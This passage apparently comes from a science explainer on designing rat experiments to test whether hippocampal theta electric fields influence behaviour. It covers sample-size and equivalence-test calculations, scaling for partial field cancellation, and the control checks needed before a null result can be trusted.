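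Van Bree and colleagues suggest a test that needs no cancellation. Activity travels along axons at about 0.3 metres per second and through field coupling at about 0.1. For a 10 Hz rhythm, the two influences would arrive half a cycle apart at 7.5 millimetres from the source and back in step at 15 millimetres, so their combined effect should weaken and then recover with distance. The prediction applies only if the field relays activity from one group of cells to the next, because a field that slightly biases the timing of distant spikes would act almost instantly.

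### How many trials it would take

Suppose a rat chooses correctly on 80% of ordinary trials and cancelling the field lowers this to 77%. For two conditions with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent trials needed in each is about

*n* = (*z*₁₋α⁄₂ + *z*₁₋β)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The *z* values come from the normal distribution. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the drop, they are 1.96 and 0.84, and *n* is about 2,940.

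Showing that the field makes no difference worth caring about takes a different calculation. Two one-sided tests ask whether the true change is above −δ and whether it is below +δ, where δ is the stated margin, and both have to succeed. If the true change is zero,

*n* = (*z*₁₋α + *z*₁₋β⁄₂)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / δ².

With each test at the 5% level and an overall power of 80%, the *z* values are 1.645 and 1.28, so a margin of three points requires about 3,050 trials per condition.

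| Aim | Field removed | Difference to detect or exclude | Trials per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a 3-point effect | All | 3 points | 2,940 |
| Detect a 3-point effect | Half | 1.5 points | 11,500 |
| Show that the effect is under 3 points | All | 3 points | 3,050 |
| Show that the effect is under 3 points | Half | 1.5 points | 12,200 |

The figures for removing half the field assume that doing so produces half the effect. With six rats each running 100 trials a day, the experiment could detect the full effect in about 10 days, but it would need 38 days if the device removed only half the field. Spending a month improving the device could easily be more useful than running trials for another month.

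Trials from one animal aren't fully independent, since a rat gets tired and full. Mixing the conditions at random within each session corrects for much of this. Differences between animals are harder to correct for. If the true effect varies from rat to rat with a standard deviation of two points, an experiment on six rats with 2,940 trials per condition has only about a 60% chance of detecting an average drop of three points, and adding rats raises that chance more than adding trials does.

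### When a null result supports "side-effect"

With 300 trials per condition, researchers might find exactly the same accuracy with and without the field. The 95% margin of error on the difference would still be about 6.4 points either way, so the result would be compatible with an effect twice as large as the one the experiment was meant to detect.

The comparison with the margin also has to account for how much of the field was left. Suppose the device removes half of it and the 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from −1 to +1 points. Dividing by *c* = 0.5, the fraction removed, gives −2 to +2 for the whole field, which is inside the three-point margin and supports the sceptic. A measured interval of −2 to +2 would become −4 to +4, which would be inconclusive. If the device removed only a tenth of the field (*c* = 0.1), a measured interval of −1 to +1 would become −10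 to +10.

Dividing by *c* is valid only if the effect is proportional to the field. If half the normal field is enough to produce the full effect, removing the other half will change nothing, however many trials the rats run. Testing at two levels, such as 50% and 90% removed, would give some indication of this, but only near-complete cancellation would settle the question.

A null result also needs evidence that the experiment could have detected an effect. Adding a field of known strength through the same electrodes should shift the output cells' spikes in the same animal. If it doesn't, the electrodes may be pointing the wrong way. Silencing the hippocampus should impair performance, which would show that the task depends on it. The device should switch on and off unpredictably from trial to trial, so that other circuits have less chance to compensate.

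If the experiment passed all these checks and the interval stayed within the margin, the researchers could say that the theta field changes this choice by less than three points in rats running this maze. They would need to run the experiment again before extending that result to slow-wave sleep, when fields may have more influence on the cells.
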